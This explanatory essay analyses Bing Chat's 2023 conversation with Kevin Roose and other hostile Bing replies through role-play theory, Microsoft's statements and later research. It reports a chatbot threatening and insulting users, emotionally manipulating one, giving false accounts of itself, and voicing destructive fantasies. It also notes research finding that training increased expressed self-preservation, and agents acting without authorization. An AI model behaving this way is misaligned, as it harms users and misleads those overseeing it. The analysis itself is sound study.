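Three months after Roose's conversation, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) made the most careful case that chatbots are playing roles, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which uses Bing Chat as one of its examples. In their account, the hidden instructions describe a character only briefly, so every later message adds to the description or overwrites part of it. A user can therefore coax the model into a role its makers never intended, sometimes without noticing. The possible roles come from the training data, which includes many examples of rejected lovers and of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves.

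Roose's conversation fits this account well, since he supplied the shadow self, its "dark wishes" and the request for something more extreme. McGregor says that Microsoft created Sydney and Roose "made it Sydney noir". He adds that stories written to warn people about AI also give a chatbot "a roadmap".

A single loaded question can have a similar effect. *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, a paper on whether language models can be conscious, treats the shadow-self replies as an example of a model being swayed by its prompt, though it attributes them to ChatGPT. It compares them with the transcript people used to argue that Google's LaMDA model was sentient. Early in that conversation, the user told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA had answered as Mount Everest when given a different opening.

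### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre rather than in a scripted play, because an actor in a scripted play has studied the part beforehand. They illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" normally doesn't pick one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

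The "ultimate fantasy" may have been like that object. The chatbot may not have had one before Roose asked, and if he had asked the same question again, the answer might have left out the nuclear codes. Shanahan and colleagues suggest checking this by asking a model the same question many times. Its answers will vary widely if it is making something up, but hardly at all if it is giving a fact it absorbed in training, such as the capital of France.

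Roose had only one answer to each question, and outsiders can no longer test the 2023 system. Nuclear codes came up twice, fourteen messages apart, but this is weak evidence of a fixed idea, because the first answer may still have been in the text the model was continuing and both of Roose's questions invited a spectacular crime. Even if the codes had come up every time, that would only show that the model gave a high probability to such a character mentioning them.

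### The mirror

Pirate Wires, an online publication that covers technology, made a ruder version of the argument the following week: "Kevin is making scary faces in a mirror, and talking to himself". Its best observation was that the six acts that stayed on the screen involved what journalists fear from AI, such as offensive messages, fake news and immoral behaviour, and that the chatbot had learned from a great deal of journalism.

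The article also claims that the chatbot was searching for scary stories about AI and summarising them, but this is a guess. Although the chatbot cited search results when it explained Jung's theory, nothing in the transcript shows a search behind the dark wishes, and a model trained on so much fiction could easily have produced them without one. The article criticises embellished retellings but itself uses one of the embellishments, "nuclear launch codes".

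The idea that the chatbot was mirroring Roose explains the first half of the conversation better than the second. After the chatbot declared its love, Roose told it he was happily married, said he was getting uncomfortable, and tried to talk about films and programming languages, but it kept returning to love. Role-play explains this more easily, because the model was continuing its own answers as well as Roose's messages, and by then its answers were full of talk about love.

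### Microsoft's explanation

The day after the conversation, Roose interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott said he didn't know why Bing had produced text about dark desires or a declaration of love. He thought the length and range of the chat might have contributed. In general, he said, the further a user teases such a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from "grounded reality".

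A fuller account appeared that night in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. The timing, which GeekWire noted, means Microsoft had acknowledged the problem before Roose's column came out. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. It gave two likely causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and most people would never see it.

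Roose's question about Jung was his fifteenth message. The request for an ultimate fantasy was his twenty-fifth.

On 17 February Microsoft limited testers to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, they had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft repeated that very long sessions could confuse the model, and said that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Under the five-turn limit, Roose's session would have ended when he asked to see the chatbot's rules, long before he mentioned a shadow self. Microsoft soon raised the limits to 6 and 60. By the end of March, users had 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

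If the role-play account is right, the limit on chat length makes sense, because a new character can develop only so far before the chat is reset. But length alone cannot explain why a search assistant would turn to threats or fantasies of destruction. A confused model could just as well have rambled about something harmless, such as the Northern Lights, which it had told Roose it would like to see.

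### The chatbot's statements about itself

People take confessions seriously because a person usually knows things about their own wishes that others don't. Several of Bing Chat's statements about itself can be checked, and they have proved unreliable.

After each of the three deletions, the chatbot accepted whatever Roose assumed in his question. After the first, it agreed that it had deleted the answer itself. After the second, when he asked why it had stopped, it wrote that it "felt uncomfortable". It did not mention a system that "monitors and filters my output" until after the third, when Roose brought up a "safety override". That explanation is close to what outsiders had worked out.

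The chatbot's definition of a safety override was almost word for word the hidden rule on harmful requests, except that "manipulate Sydney" became "manipulate you". With that change, the rule described the chatbot manipulating users instead of the other way around.

One of its memories probably also came from a hidden rule. Early on, Roose asked about a time when somebody made a harmful request, and the chatbot described a person who wanted "a joke that can hurt a group of people". Another hidden rule was for Sydney to decline "jokes that can hurt a group of people". The chatbot later told Roose that he was the first person who had ever talked to it, which contradicts that memory and its claims about Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, the colleagues it had invented.

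In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin gives a general reason for distrusting such statements. He points out that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so they would write about feelings whether they had any or not. Supposing that the feelings are real does not help explain the statements.

Shevlin's example is a newer model, Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. The company had a copy of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a real vending machine business in its offices. Claudius managed the accounts badly, claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods to customers wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Shevlin mentions no request for it to imagine another self. Models can evidently misdescribe themselves without a user leading them to do so, though a later model from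 another company can't show what happened inside Bing Chat.

Even if the deleted fantasy had survived and included the sentence "I want to steal nuclear codes", it would be poor evidence of a desire, because the chatbot's statements about itself are unreliable. For the same reason, statements that make the chatbot look better, such as "this is not the real me", can't show that it had no desires.

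### Is there an actor behind the role?

Shevlin also finds a gap in the role-play account. When an improvising actor plays someone angry, the anger is pretended, but the actor really does intend to portray it, and that intention explains the performance. If a language model has no mental states at all, it is unclear who is playing the role.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot is role-playing "all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. In their view, a jailbreak shows that a model trained on all kinds of human behaviour can produce nasty characters, and does not expose a hidden agenda. However, their paper deals mainly with models before fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their account.

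Shevlin thinks the reply works for raw models. He compares their output to the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which players each add to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can make sense even though it has no single author. He finds the reply less convincing for today's assistants, which keep a steady personality, take in new information and use tools. He also suggests that belief and desire may be "shallow" concepts, which people can apply to a system without caring much how it works inside, whereas pain and nausea depend on particular bodily machinery.

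If a chatbot could want something in this thin sense, a fair test would be whether it kept pursuing it when circumstances changed. The supposed desire for nuclear codes fails this test, because the chatbot mentioned them only in answer to two questions that invited such a response and never returned to them unprompted.

If anything in the transcript resembles a want, it is the chatbot's declaration of love, much more than its answer about nuclear codes. The chatbot kept professing love for most of an hour despite Roose's resistance, and resumed after helping him choose a rake. However, Microsoft said that long sessions made Bing repetitive, which may be enough to explain this persistence.

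### Hostile replies to other users

Microsoft could have released an unsafe product whether or not the chatbot wanted anything. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued this at the time in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a collection of hostile replies to different users. He considered the replies "definitely worse" than the ChatGPT jailbreaks he had seen, and was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be.

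His comparison with ChatGPT exposes a weakness in the role-play account. ChatGPT was also a language model playing an assistant, so role-play explains why either program could produce a menacing character, but not why Bing Chat did so more readily. Explaining that difference requires looking at the particular model, its training and its instructions.

Hubinger's "scary hypothesis" was that Bing Chat used a larger model, and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. A commenter on his post offered the more ordinary explanation that Microsoft was using a hastily prepared version of GPT-4. The commenter thought this version had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly, and that web search results then added unpredictable material to the conversation. The commenter later wrote "I was right", saying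 this had been confirmed.

That kind of training does not reliably fix the problem. Shanahan and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Ethan Perez and others, which found that some forms of it made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Hubinger cites the same work as evidence for his hypothesis. The experiment came before Bing Chat, so it shows that training can change a model's character for the worse, but not whether this happened at Microsoft.

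In the best-known case in Hubinger's collection, the chatbot's alarming reply was one of two options the user had offered, largely in his own words. The user was Marvin von Hagen, who had published the chatbot's rules. In *Sydney aka Bing found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, he quotes it as telling him "My rules are more important than not harming you". Boing Boing's *Bing I will not harm you unless you harm me first* (2023) prints his question. He had given his name, asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him, and asked which was more important, protecting its rules from him "or not to harm me".

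The question was leading, but von Hagen provoked the chatbot much less than Roose did. He didn't ask it to play a character or consider a hypothetical, and his question gave it the option of not harming him. The reply opens with "this is Bing", a greeting the chatbot was supposed to use only at the start of a conversation, according to its hidden rules. The hostility therefore came in the first exchange, after a web search for his name. Microsoft's explanation about long sessions doesn't cover this case, and a limit of five turns would not have prevented it.

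Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press seems to have provoked the chatbot even less. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, describes how the chatbot first complained about news coverage of its mistakes, then called O'Brien ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. The report doesn't mention a shadow self, but without a full transcript, readers can't see what O'Brien had typed.

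A collection of the worst replies can't show how common they were. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that these were "literally a handful of examples" among about a million tester previews, and that the company did not regret the release. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that releasing a product to so many people in this way was not responsible. Mehdi may well have been right about the rate, but a low rate is a weak defence when a search engine produces threats against a user who has just introduced himself.

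Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, favoured the role-play explanation but was still worried. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, his best guess was that the chatbot was acting out "a kind of story it's seen before". He had no access to Bing Chat and relied on what others posted. Asked whether its behaviour was a first sign of the risks he had written about, he answered "yes and no".

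### What it could do

Bing Chat could only write to the person using it, so manipulating its own users was the only item on its visible list that it could do. Shanahan and colleagues warned that a vulnerable person who believed the character had feelings would be open to emotional manipulation.

They also warned that a model with access to email, social media or a bank account could do real damage while playing a role. Someone who lost money to such a program would find "little consolation" in learning that it was only acting. By 2026 some AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, had acted on real computer systems without authorization. Roose's reassurance that Bing could only talk about destructive acts therefore applies only to the product he tested in 2023.
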